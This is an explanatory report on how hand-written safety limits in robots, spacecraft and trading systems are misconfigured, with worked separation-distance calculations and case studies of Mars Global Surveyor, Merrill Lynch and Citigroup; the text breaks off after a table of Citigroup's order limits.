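# Misconfigured safety limits: how hand-written limits, thresholds and checks fail

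## What a hand-written safety limit is and how it can fail

A safety limit is a stated bound on what a machine or computer system may do, such as a maximum speed, a temperature at which an alarm sounds, or a list of permitted actions. A hand-written limit is one whose value a person chose and entered, rather than one imposed by physics or learned from data. Robots, aircraft, spacecraft, trains, medical pumps, trading systems, cloud services and AI agents all run under hand-written limits. The value is often stored in a file or table called a declarative configuration, which states what must hold, and separate software reads and enforces it.

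This arrangement lets an engineer adjust a limit for one factory or one patient without rewriting a program. However, the software will also accept many configurations that do not give the protection people rely on. Such a configuration is called a misconfiguration, and because the software has accepted it, there is often no error message.

### From a typed number to a stopped machine

A person chooses a value for the safety limit, ideally from a risk assessment, which is a written study of who could get hurt and how. The value goes into the configuration, and a monitor, in software or hardware, continually compares the state of the system with it. When the state passes the value, the machine stops or slows down, an alarm sounds, or the system refuses a request. *Safety Menu Settings*, from the robot maker Universal Robots, describes the same process for the company's robot arms. The safety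 system takes its values from the input fields on a screen and detects when the robot exceeds them, and the controller then stops the robot or reduces its speed.

FANUC's *Dual Check Safety Function Operator's Manual* (2012), for the company's industrial robots, gives a simple example of a joint limit. A motorised turntable carries workpieces between a robot and an operator. If the motor can turn the table through two full circles in either direction, the table faces the same way at several angle readings, and its unsafe side can face the front at a reading outside the range the engineer had in mind. The remedy is to limit the joint to angles between −180° and 180°.

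The engineer enters these numbers on the teach pendant, the handheld panel that controls the robot, then enables the check, names the axis and picks a reaction, in this case "Stop Category 0", which cuts the motor power at once. The new limit has no effect yet because the controller keeps two copies of each safety value, one that people can edit and one in a separate area of memory that the monitor reads. To copy the numbers across, the engineer issues an "apply" command and types a four-digit code. The controller then displays the values in the second copy, and the engineer confirms them, a step known as readback. The change takes effect only after somebody switches the controller off and on again. FANUC then asks for a live trial of the function.

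Once the limit is in force, two independent processors read the table's angle from the motor's own sensors and cross-check each other's data. If the angle passes 180°, they shut off the motor through two separate channels, but momentum carries the table further before it stops. Doosan Robotics' *Robot Limits* cautions that a limit is the condition that triggers the stop, and that the robot may come to rest somewhere else. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* describes an arm that starts to slow down before it reaches a joint limit. The same 180° limit can therefore be where one machine starts braking and where another stops moving. An engineer who copies the number from one machine to another without calculating the stopping distance may get a looser limit than expected.

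A limit's reaction matters as much as its value. FANUC's menu also offers a reaction called "Not stop", which the turntable example uses properly for a pair of limits at 5° and −5° that only produce a signal for another check to read. If an engineer picked "Not stop" by mistake for the 180° limit, the limit would have the correct value and be enabled and in force, but it would not affect the table's motion.

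### Soft limits, safety-rated functions and mechanical stops

An ordinary software limit, or soft limit, is part of a robot's normal motion control and is meant to keep the machine from damaging itself. The German maker KUKA (2015) writes that its software limit switches "only serve as machine protection". They use the motors to brake the arm under servo control, which suggests that the limit would stop working if the controller lost command of the motors. Yamaha warns that its soft limit is "not a safety-related function intended to protect the human body" and tells users to rely on mechanical stoppers to protect people.

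A safety-rated function is a protective function that the maker has built and certified to a stated reliability. The two-processor joint check in the turntable example is one. It is rated performance level d, the second highest of five levels, under ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* gives the same rating for that company's robots and puts the probability of a dangerous failure below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each function, or less than one dangerous failure in 600 years of continuous running.

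A mechanical stop is a solid obstacle that the arm runs into. Schneider Electric's *Product Overview of Mechanical Limit Stops* describes stops sized to absorb the kinetic energy of an axis at its nominal load and speed. The company warns that, for the robot the document covers, only these stops meet the requirements of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, for restricting the space around the machine. It also warns that using software limits instead could cause death or serious injury. Buyers have to order the stops separately, so a factory robot can easily have its soft limits set but no stops fitted. Some joints cannot have stops at all, and on several Yamaha models the rotating axis has none.

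Software can still protect people if the maker has rated the function for safety. Hyundai Robotics' *Axis limiting devices* describes a collaborative robot, a type meant to work close to people, that does not support mechanical axis limits and offers safety-rated soft limits instead. The soft limit in Epson's *Soft Axis Limiting* is one of the controller's safety functions, but robot safety standards do not allow it to replace a single-axis mechanical stop.

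A rated limit and an unrated one are hard to tell apart by looking, since both can appear as a pair of angles in a table. Epson's users set the safety range in one program and other ranges elsewhere, and the company warns that the two are not linked, so users have to keep them consistent. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, notes in its technical manual that built-in safety functions are not readily apparent from outside the robot. Someone has to open the safety configuration on the display, and OSHA wants trained professionals to verify the settings.

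### How software can enforce a wrong limit perfectly

A safety-rated function checks a limit reliably, but its rating doesn't cover whether the limit is correct. Doosan Robotics makes arms whose joints can all turn 360° in either direction, and for a robot that stands on the ground it recommends limiting the second axis to ±95° to prevent a collision. Suppose somebody types 195 instead of 95. A test of whether the entry is physically possible would pass it, because the joint can reach 195°. Comparing the readings of two processors would reveal no discrepancy, because both would read 195. A checksum, a short number computed from a file to detect changes, would confirm that the file still holds what the person typed. The monitor would reliably enforce the 195° limit, but the arm would hit the ground before reaching it.

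FANUC sells its safety system mainly on the fact that it checks everything twice, but the manual warns that with an incorrect setting the safety function "does not work correctly" and somebody could be seriously injured. Universal Robots warns that values different from those in the risk assessment can leave hazards in place. The monitor cannot detect a wrong value because it has only the value and the current state of the machine, not the reason for the value, such as where the fence stands or how far a person can reach. Adding more processors does not help, because each of them reads the same value.

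### Five kinds of fault

A limit can go wrong in ways other than a typing mistake. This report provisionally divides the failures into five types, which do not come from any standard. A single accident can involve several of them.

1. The value is wrong from the start, as with the 195° above.
2. The limit is stale: it was right when somebody set it, and a later change has made it wrong. Doosan Robotics lets users widen the joint range of a robot that they mount on a pillar. If they later move that robot to the floor and keep the configuration, the old range lets the arm strike the ground. KUKA requires users to test all safety functions again after any modification.
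3. The check is disabled. Somebody has switched it off, bypassed it or narrowed it until it no longer protects. SEW-Eurodrive's *Software limit switches*, from a manufacturer of industrial drives, describes a setting that does this. With the switches off, the robot can leave its permitted range, and all that remains is a warning and a note to turn them back on.
4. The limit is on file but not in force. The right number is in the configuration and the monitor is not using it. The turntable limit was in this condition until the engineer restarted the controller. The controller does raise an alarm about values that nobody has applied, but FANUC points out that this alarm is not a safety function, and that in some situations an operator can clear it while the new values are still not in effect. KUKA describes a similar gap: when a user transfers a new project to the controller, its safety configuration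 overwrites the factory one, and somebody then has to activate it.
5. The limit is broader than its author meant, so that it permits things the author wanted to rule out. A safety plane, an invisible wall for a robot, can restrict the tool alone or the tool and the elbow, as Universal Robots explains. An engineer who thinks of the whole arm and selects the tool alone has left the elbow free to go through. In computing, the typical case is an access rule that opens a whole storage system when its author had one folder in mind.

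These faults can overlap, as the last and the first do when a robot is mounted on a rail. Depending on how the engineer has configured the rail, a zone in a FANUC controller either stays fixed to the floor or travels with the robot. The coordinates are identical in both cases. If the zone moves into a walkway, whether to call them wrong or too broad is partly a matter of taste. The difference between a disabled check and a limit that is not in force is clearer, because someone has removed a protection by disabling the check, while the limit never took effect.

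### Too loose and too tight

A limit can also be too loose or too strict. Doosan Robotics lets users set a robot's collision sensitivity from 1% to 100%. At 1%, the robot seldom detects a collision, so it may keep pushing against a person. At 100%, it reacts to very slight forces and is likely to stop for some harmless ones.

A loose limit causes no trouble on an ordinary day, so people may learn that it was loose only when they need it. Defaults can be loose. For example, Doosan Robotics sets the speed limit of each joint to its maximum until a user lowers it, and Hyundai Robotics' *joint limit parameter* gives the safety limit on a joint's angle a default identical to the robot's soft limit. People can notice a tight limit within an hour, because it produces nuisance alarms (alarms or stops when there is no real danger), and each one wastes time. Workers therefore have a daily reason to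 complain about tight limits but not loose ones, which puts pressure on whoever maintains the configuration to raise the value or switch the check off.

German evidence suggests that people give in to this pressure. Workers see safeguards as a nuisance when a machine's safety design does not fit the work, according to *Stop defeating*, a page addressed to machine manufacturers. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that the research institute of the German accident insurers surveyed 840 workplace-safety specialists. Based on their answers, more than a quarter of machines had manipulated protective devices, which led to about 10,000 injuries a year, and management mostly tolerated the manipulation. These figures cover protective devices in general, so they do not give a rate for software limits.

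A designer can let users suspend an inconvenient safety alarm temporarily. When an engineer tries out a new boundary on a FANUC robot, the alarm about unapplied values would block every movement and force a restart after each small change. The controller lets the engineer suspend that alarm, but only in a manual test mode and while holding down keys on the pendant. The alarm comes back when the engineer releases the keys.

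### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes the monitor cannot make the comparison because a sensor has failed, the configuration file is missing, or the server that holds the rules does not respond. The designers decide beforehand what the system does in that case. A system that fails closed blocks the action, and a system that fails open lets it through. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes failing open, which it describes as falling back, on an error, to a state less secure than other available states. The emergency-stop circuit described in Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* fails closed, so cutting one of its wires stops the robot just as exceeding a limit would.

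Two robot controllers respond differently to a similar lack of position information. A robot does not have valid joint angles until it has gone through referencing, the routine that finds its zero position. The soft limits that SEW-Eurodrive describes take effect only when the positions are valid, so they do not apply when an operator moves the robot by hand control before referencing. KUKA's safety controller stops the robot if a position sensor lacks its calibration while the monitoring of the arm's speed through space is active. The operator then has to use a special retraction mode with a maximum of 250 mm per second. The more permissive design has a practical reason, since blocking all movement until the position is valid might make referencing impossible.

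Failing closed is not always the safe choice either. Training Camp's *fail open*, a glossary entry from a training firm, gives the example of electronically controlled doors on an escape route, which must unlock when the power fails so that people can get out. But a lock on sensitive data that opened on failure would let in any attacker who could crash it. Under the US standards agency's definition, NIST's *fail safe*, a shutdown that prevents damage to life and property may still compromise security. A limit that fails closed also stops the machine whenever a sensor breaks, even when there is no danger. Operators see these stops as nuisance alarms, which give them more reason to look for a way to bypass the limit.

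## How a robot's limits are calculated, and how wrong values arise

Many of a robot's safety limits come from a calculation or a measurement, so a value can be wrong before anybody types it in. The rules for working out these values are in ISO 10218, the robot safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 (ISO, 2025) is for the companies that make robots. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) is for integrators, the companies that fit a robot with a tool, install it and program it for a particular job. Integrators normally set the limits.

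Until 2025, the detailed rules for robots that share a space with people were in a separate 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO has now merged most of it into the new edition of its robot safety standard. ISO has also stopped using the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. An arm that is safe when it carries a box of tissues may be unsafe when it carries a hot metal bolt.

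### From a risk assessment to a number

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions chapter by chapter. The new edition refers integrators to ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, for a general method of assessing risk instead of setting out its own. However, it lists 22 tasks that integrators have to consider, up from ten, from commissioning to disposal. For each task, the integrator works out where a person could stand or reach, which parts of the robot could hit them, and how badly, then picks a protective measure.

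There are two main ways to protect people who work next to a moving arm without a fence. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it weak enough not to injure anyone. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the moving arm away from people. Sensors measure the distance between them, and the robot slows down or stops when the distance gets too short. Marvel and Norcross write in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* that observer systems outside the robot provide this function.

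The standard puts the formula for the separation distance in a binding annex and the contact limits in an annex that is only informative. Hartmann and colleagues still consider the contact limits essential for configuring a robot, because the standard's main text refers to them.

### Limits for contact

A robot can clamp a hand against a table, or it can bump into a hand that is free to move away. The standard calls the first quasi-static contact and the second transient contact. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the association of German accident insurers, lists limits for 29 points on the body, which ISO/TS 15066 also uses. Some of them are:

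| Body region | Clamping force | Clamping pressure | Impact force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | no value |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 320 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 440 N |

A contact has to stay below both the force limit and the pressure limit. A sharp edge can produce high pressure with little force, and a padded surface can press hard on deep tissue while the pressure on the skin stays low.

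The pressure limits come from an experiment with 100 people, which measured the point at which pressure became painful. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the participants had begun to feel pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to stay below the lowest grade on a medical scale of injuries. DGUV considers them sufficiently conservative. But in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), Behrens, Pliske and colleagues describe most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature. They tested 112 people to get better limits. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 edition kept the old values.

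The newer limits can be much lower. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a spreadsheet based on the newer research, gives a worked example with impact limits of 250 N for the hand and 150 N for the arm. Under the older values, they would be 280 N and at least 300 N. The comparison is only rough, because the newer figures depend on the stiffness of the measuring device. Still, an integrator could follow the current standard and set a speed at which the robot fails the newer test for the arm.

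The integrator cannot enter these limits directly into the controller, because they apply to a person's body and the controller monitors the robot's own speed, torque and position. Instead, the integrator mounts a sprung measuring device where the hand or arm would be and lets the robot hit it. If the force or pressure is too high, the integrator lowers the robot's force and speed limits and repeats the measurement. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator has to change the hardware, for example by adding padding or rounding the edges. DGUV does not let integrators count limits that are not safety functions, so they have to switch these off for the measurement or assume the worst case. Otherwise, an ordinary soft limit could make the result look better than it is.

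The speed that passes the test then becomes the limit. Integrators typically choose one constant speed for the most restrictive collision possible at the workplace, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, and this makes each work cycle longer. An integrator under pressure to speed up production therefore has a reason to leave out the worst collision as unlikely.

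Some people calculate the contact force instead of measuring it. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* set the maximum torque of a KUKA arm to 25 Nm, which corresponds to a force of 25 ÷ 0.8 = 31.25 N at a distance of 0.8 m from the joint. Over an assumed contact area of 4 cm², that force gives a pressure of 7.8 N/cm². Both values are far below the limits for the face.

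But the result depends on the distance from the joint and the contact area. At 0.2 m from the joint, the same torque produces 125 N, almost twice the limit for the face. If a small edge with an area of 0.25 cm² makes the contact, 31.25 N exceeds the pressure limit. The researchers reduced the effect of distance by placing the robot so that the lever was longest when the arm was closest to the participant. The calculation also leaves out the momentum of the moving arm. Mitsubishi Electric's *MELFA CR750 Series Instruction Manual* lists a related gap among the risks that remain with the robot's safety functions. The torque function monitors the motor of each axis, not what each part of the arm produces.

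### The protective separation distance

If the integrator wants to prevent contact altogether, the limit is a distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) defines it as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. In a simplified form, the formula is:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's walking speed towards the robot, T_r is the system's reaction time, and T_s is the robot's stopping time. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stops. The second term is how far the robot travels at its speed v_r before it begins to brake, and B is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the integrator uses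 1.6 m/s, as *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains.

Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s over 0.15 m, and the allowances come to 0.3 m. These values are correct for the payload the integrator entered, but the real payload is heavier, so the robot needs 0.5 s and 0.25 m to stop.

| Term | Payload as entered | Real payload |
|---|---|---|
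| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation distance | 1.19 m | 1.61 m |

The configured distance is 0.42 m too short. Only 0.10 m of this comes from the longer braking distance. The other 0.32 m is how far the person walks in the extra 0.2 s. If the system issues the stop command at exactly 1.19 m and the robot brakes evenly, the person reaches the robot's arm while it is still moving at about 0.14 m/s, even if the sensors make no error and the person does not reach out.

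Integrators can also rearrange the formula to find the highest safe speed at a given distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) derives the equation for this. With the heavier payload, the robot in the example may move at no more than 0.68 m/s when the person is 1.19 m away. The wrong payload value had raised this limit by almost half.

The inputs should also agree with each other. If a robot brakes evenly, its braking distance is half its speed multiplied by its stopping time, which gives the 0.15 m in the example. The survey *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a worked example in which a robot moving at 5 m/s stops in 0.1 s over a distance of 50 mm. Even braking would take 250 mm, so the three numbers are consistent only if the robot loses most of its speed almost immediately. With 250 mm, the separation distance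 would be 0.44 m instead of the survey's 0.236 m (both without the allowances for the person). Someone who reused the result without checking the inputs would not notice the discrepancy.

### False inputs

It isn't clear how often integrators get these values wrong. In the guide to its conversion table, DGUV writes that many applications in earlier studies exceeded the contact limits unnecessarily because their safety parameters were set incorrectly. DGUV calls the resulting hazards avoidable but does not give a number.

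The payload is easy to set wrongly because it includes both the tool and the part the robot carries, and either can change. Both parts of the 2025 standard have a clause on setting it. Universal Robots tells users whose robot keeps making protective stops to check the payload first, along with the tool centre point and the centre of gravity. A likely reason is that a controller can detect a collision only if it correctly accounts for the torque the load itself needs, and an unexpected weight registers as someone pushing on the arm. A wrong payload value can therefore cause unnecessary protective stops. If a technician responds by reducing the collision sensitivity, the stops may end, but every calculation that uses the payload will still use the wrong value.

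The tool centre point is the point on the tool whose position and speed the controller calculates. If somebody fits a longer tool without updating the tool centre point setting, the controller monitors a point partway along the tool. For example, if an arm turns about its base with the monitored point 0.8 m from the axis and the real tip 1 m from it, the tip moves at about 312 mm/s when the controller calculates 250 mm/s. Even when the setting is correct, monitoring the tool centre point does not check the speed of the whole robot. Mitsubishi Electric's speed function monitors only that point, and the company warns that other parts of the arm may move faster in some postures.

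Stopping times usually come from the manufacturer and apply only under certain conditions. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* has graphs for different speeds and for payloads of about 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum. The graphs apply only to particular acceleration settings, with all other settings at their defaults. An integrator who looks up the right payload but has changed the acceleration may read the wrong stopping time.

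The published times also assume that nothing is broken. For stops caused by an open safeguard, such as a gate, Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* tells users to add 500 ms if they account for single failures. A person walks 0.8 m in that time, so the 1.19 m in the example would increase to at least 1.99 m. For the stopping distance, Epson tells users to assume that each axis keeps moving until it reaches its mechanical stop. The position of the stops, rather than a braking distance from a graph, then determines the size of the dangerous area.

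Calculated stopping distances have similar problems. *Safe Stopping Distance*, a chapter from a Mitsubishi manual, adds the distance travelled during the reaction time to half the maximum speed multiplied by the stopping time, then multiplies the sum by a safety factor. The user chooses the factor, and the minimum of 1 adds no margin. The chapter describes the result as approximate, because the stopping time varies with the robot's posture and condition, and recommends measuring it on the actual system.

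Some robots have no single stopping time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies a related formula from another standard, ISO 13855, to a walking robot next to a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone interrupts them. The formula calculates a distance by multiplying the person's speed by the total stopping time and adding an allowance for how far a hand can get through the beams. But a humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops, so its stopping time depends on where it is in its stride. It may also be walking towards the curtain. The researchers restricted the robot's route and speed and used the longest stopping time they had measured. They present the distance as a worst-case bound and do not claim it is certified.

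The 2025 standard partly remedies this with two safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. Hartmann and colleagues explain that manufacturers of robots without these functions have to measure stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, load and reach. A robot with the functions can enforce the value that the integrator used in the formula, but it would presumably still need the correct payload to predict how quickly it can stop.

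### Defaults and placeholders

A safety limit that nobody sets keeps its default value. Hyundai Robotics' *Robot limiting parameters* gives a default force limit of 150 N for the tool, which users can change to anything from 50 to 1,000 N. The default is above the clamping limits for the hand (140 N), the abdomen (110 N) and the face (65 N), so an integrator who leaves it unchanged has not set a limit for contact with a hand. The default would not necessarily injure someone, because the force on a person also depends on how quickly the robot reacts and what it hits.

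Hyundai Robotics' default speed limit for the tool is 1,500 mm/s. If the robot in the separation example moved at this speed and braked equally hard, the required distance would be 1.67 m instead of 1.19 m. The company warns users to consider the reaction time when they configure a speed limit. It can do little more when it sets a default, because it does not know what tool the robot will carry or how close people will be. A default can also be strict but easy to relax. ABB's *Product manual* (2023) for one of its robots gives a default speed of 250 mm/s for a warning area and includes instructions for changing it to "any required value".

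A placeholder is a value that engineers enter when they don't yet know the real one. SEW-Eurodrive's *Configuring MOVIKIT® Robotics* says that if the customer has not specified any software limit switches, engineers can set very high values to make them ineffective. They can do the same with acceleration limits that the customer has not communicated. The document gives the example of an emergency-stop deceleration of 1,000,000 mm/s², about a hundred times the acceleration of gravity.

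This advice appears among the steps for setting up a robot whose limits nobody has supplied, although out of context it sounds like advice to remove a protection. The next step is to set up a physics simulation with data from the robot's design software. An invented limit might stop harmless movements, and someone might later mistake it for a customer requirement. The advice also applies only to soft limits, so any rated functions or fences that protect people stay in place.

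The placeholder becomes dangerous if it stays in the configuration after commissioning. A limit with an enormous value is still enabled, so anyone who checks only whether the limits are active will find nothing wrong. The placeholder may also end up in another calculation. At the example deceleration, a robot moving at 1 m/s would stop within about a millimetre, which no real arm of this kind could do. Using this figure in the separation formula would give about 0.56 m, less than half the correct 1.19 m. A note beside the value identifying it as a placeholder and naming who must replace it would prevent much of this.

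### Settings that affect a limit without being one

A limit can become wrong without being changed, because the monitor also relies on other settings. One is a joint's gear ratio, the number of turns the motor makes for each turn of the arm. The controller measures the motor's rotation and uses the ratio to calculate the arm's speed. On some ABB robots, changing the gear ratio or other settings that describe the arm's geometry affects the safety function that limits the robot to 250 mm/s while someone works beside it. People can change these settings from the teach pendant or a PC, although they are not supposed to.

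Suppose a joint has a true ratio of 100 and somebody enters 120. The controller then underestimates the arm's speed by a sixth, so when it calculates 250 mm/s, the arm is moving at 300 mm/s. The limit is still set to 250 mm/s, so a person who checks only the safety limits would find the right number.

An incorrect zero position for a joint can cause the same kind of error. Mitsubishi Electric warns that it cannot ensure safety if the origin settings are incorrect. If the zero position is off by 5°, so is every angle limit on that joint, which makes a difference of 11 cm at the end of an arm with a 1.3 m reach. The arm could then pass through a safety plane near a walkway by about that much.

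Filter times are another example. Many safety inputs ignore very short signals so that electrical interference doesn't stop the machine. On the Mitsubishi safety unit in *Safe Stopping Distance*, the filter's initial setting delays the stop signal by 10 ms, and an error in reading the input can delay it by up to 72 ms. In the example, each extra 10 ms adds 2.6 cm to the separation distance because the person and the robot both keep moving, so a 72 ms delay adds about 19 cm. A technician who lengthens the filter time to stop nuisance alarms may not realise that the separation distance depends on it.

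One safety limit can be an input to another. *Safe Stopping Distance* treats the monitored speed as the robot's maximum speed, so raising it also increases the stopping distance. The controller might not update a separation distance that the integrator calculated on paper. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard requires the integrator to give the user the safety functions' settings and response times and, for separation monitoring, the stopping distances. A later technician can use these to redo the calculation before changing the speed, provided that the documents also record the payload and tool the integrator assumed.

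## Limits entered wrongly or set too loosely to bind

A correctly calculated value can still do harm if somebody enters it in the wrong place. In 2006, engineers sent a small correction to Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA spacecraft orbiting Mars, and accidentally switched off the limits on its solar arrays. At the banks Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, staff entered the limits they intended, but these were so high that enormous mistaken orders could pass.

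### The loss of Mars Global Surveyor

NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, traces the loss to September 2005. The spacecraft had two redundant control systems, and engineers meant to keep their settings identical. One setting, which the engineers had to update from time to time, was the angle of the main antenna in contingency mode, which the spacecraft enters after a fault. In September 2005, they updated the two systems on separate occasions and typed the angle with slightly different precision.

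The difference was too small to matter, but the operations team decided to correct it after a later readout of the full memory showed that the two copies did not match. In June 2006, the team sent a command that wrote data directly into the onboard computer's memory, but specified the wrong addresses. The upload disabled the limits on the position of the solar arrays and corrupted the antenna's contingency angle, the setting the team had wanted to correct.

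Neither error had any visible effect for five months, because normal operation never used the faulty values. A position limit matters only when a command would take the array past it, and the contingency angle matters only in contingency mode. In an early account in SpaceNews, a programme official said the array reached its stop "as the geometry evolved", presumably because the arrays needed different positions as the spacecraft's orientation to the Sun changed.

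On 2 November 2006, controllers sent a routine command to turn the arrays away from the Sun and keep temperatures under control. The board reconstructed what happened next:

1. With its limits disabled, one array turned until it hit its mechanical stop.
2. The fault-protection software registered a stuck joint and put the spacecraft into contingency mode.
3. The spacecraft turned to an orientation that exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight, and the battery overheated.
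4. The power-management software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and ended the battery's charging too early on each orbit.
5. The other battery kept charging, but not enough to supply the whole spacecraft. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours.
6. Because of the corrupted angle, the antenna pointed away from Earth, so controllers could not see the problem or correct it.

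The automatic response makes sense for an array that really is stuck because, as Spaceflight Now explains, turning the whole spacecraft to point the array towards the Sun maintains the power supply. But this array was not stuck, and the designers had not made sure that the new orientation was safe for the battery.

Controllers' last chance to see the trouble was a 13-minute contact on 2 November. The spacecraft sent many alarms, but its data also indicated that the array was moving freely on the backup drive controller and showed no sign of immediate danger. At the next scheduled contact, about two hours later, the main receivers detected no signal. NASA ended its recovery efforts in January 2007. Because nobody could examine the spacecraft afterwards, the board describes the June upload only as the likely cause.

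### Why the procedures did not catch the error

The review board found that the team had followed its procedures and that the procedures were inadequate. According to Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure*, the board's chair, Dolly Perkins, said the procedures did not require operators to double-check an upload or test its effects beforehand. She added that nothing obvious between June and November would have alerted anyone to the mistake.

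Checking the number alone would probably not have helped, because the mistake was in the address. Readback could also have missed it. If the engineers had read back only the addresses in their command, they would have seen the data they had just sent and could have taken it as confirmation. They needed to compare the full memory before and after the upload, which would have shown unintended changes elsewhere. The team already knew how to make a full readout, since that was how it had found the original mismatch.

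A simulator trial could also have caught the error, but only if somebody had commanded the array past its limit or put the simulated spacecraft into contingency mode. The real spacecraft ran normally for five months with the error, so a test of normal operation would have missed it.

NASA announced that the board was finalising recommendations for other missions, including more thorough reviews of all non-routine changes to stored data. This rule may not have covered the June upload, which the abstract of NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) calls "a routine memory load command". A team that regards a change as routine may skip the extra review, so it would be safer to base the rule on what a change can overwrite than on how unusual it seems.

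The slip was easier to make because Mars Global Surveyor, essentially a 1980s design, required engineers to specify memory addresses. A NASA manager told Scientific American that operators of newer spacecraft send higher-level commands, and the onboard computer finds the data. This removes the risk of entering a wrong address, although an engineer can still choose the wrong setting.

The spacecraft had just entered its fourth mission extension, and NASA had reduced the mission's budget and staff over the years. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but it thought they could increase risk. It also wrote that the mission should have had periodic reviews of whether the control settings still suited the spacecraft. Such a review might have found the disabled limits if it had compared the values in memory with the intended ones, since the engineers' own records would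 have shown only the values they thought they had sent.

### Merrill Lynch's order limits

Brokers with direct access to US stock exchanges must have controls that prevent mistaken orders. Merrill Lynch had four, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a lawyer's summary of the case. They checked an order's share count, dollar value and price, and whether it was a duplicate. All four were hard blocks, which stop an order outright.

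Senior managers of the business units chose the thresholds. In July 2011, most orders from the unit that traded shares for institutions had a limit of between 5 million and 25 million shares, along with a value limit of $250 million. *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), an announcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that the firm applied a limit of 5 million shares per order to a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. A trader could have placed a single order for 63 days' worth of trading without reaching the limit. After the SEC began investigating, the firm reduced some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000.

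Much smaller orders disrupted the market. In April 2013, the firm used the wrong algorithm for a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds. Even a limit of 5 million shares would have been 13 times the size of that order. The SEC counted at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

Merrill Lynch reviewed its controls periodically. The reviewers checked that the controls worked as expected but did not consider whether the thresholds were low enough to be effective. A hard block at 25 million shares passes such a review because it stops an order for 26 million.

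*Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), published by ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, reports that some of the firm's desks had limits too high to be expected to prevent mistaken orders without other controls. The firm had filed more than 200 petitions with the exchanges over clearly erroneous trades, which was ample evidence that mistakes were getting through.

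A lower size limit would not have prevented one of the worst incidents. In May 2013, less than a minute before trading ended for the day, a trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko. The trader then worried that part of the order was stuck and entered another for 150,000 shares, with instructions to trade aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to $0.01.

The first order was about 12% of the stock's average daily volume, and the two together were about 16%. A limit set at, say, 30% of daily volume would have allowed both. The main danger was selling so many shares so quickly, and a control on how far the price could move would have guarded against that better. The exchanges found that some of the firm's desks had missed the 2011 deadline for a control that rejected orders priced too far from the market.

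Merrill Lynch settled with the SEC for $12.5 million, and the exchanges fined it another $3 million. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. In InvestmentNews' *SEC fines Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes*, a Bank of America spokesman said that exchanges had cancelled the erroneous trades in most instances and that the bank knew of no client who had been harmed. That limits the harm the SEC can show, but the exchanges cancelled the trades after the firm's own limits had let the orders through.

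### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London trading firm had more layers of protection, and several of them worked. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order system let traders enter a basket's size either in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. With the index at $7,684.40, this created a basket of 349 stocks worth about $444 billion.

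Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (*Final Notice*, 2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (*Final Notice*, 2024), found that a missing price had helped to hide the mistake. One field on the screen multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them. An empty field would have been safer than a default that produced a believable number.

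The system then compared the orders with two kinds of limit. A trader could not override a hard block, but could dismiss the warning from a soft block and continue. The main limits were:

| What the limit applied to | Soft block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the order for one stock | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Order for one stock as a share of its average daily volume | 30% | None |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | None |

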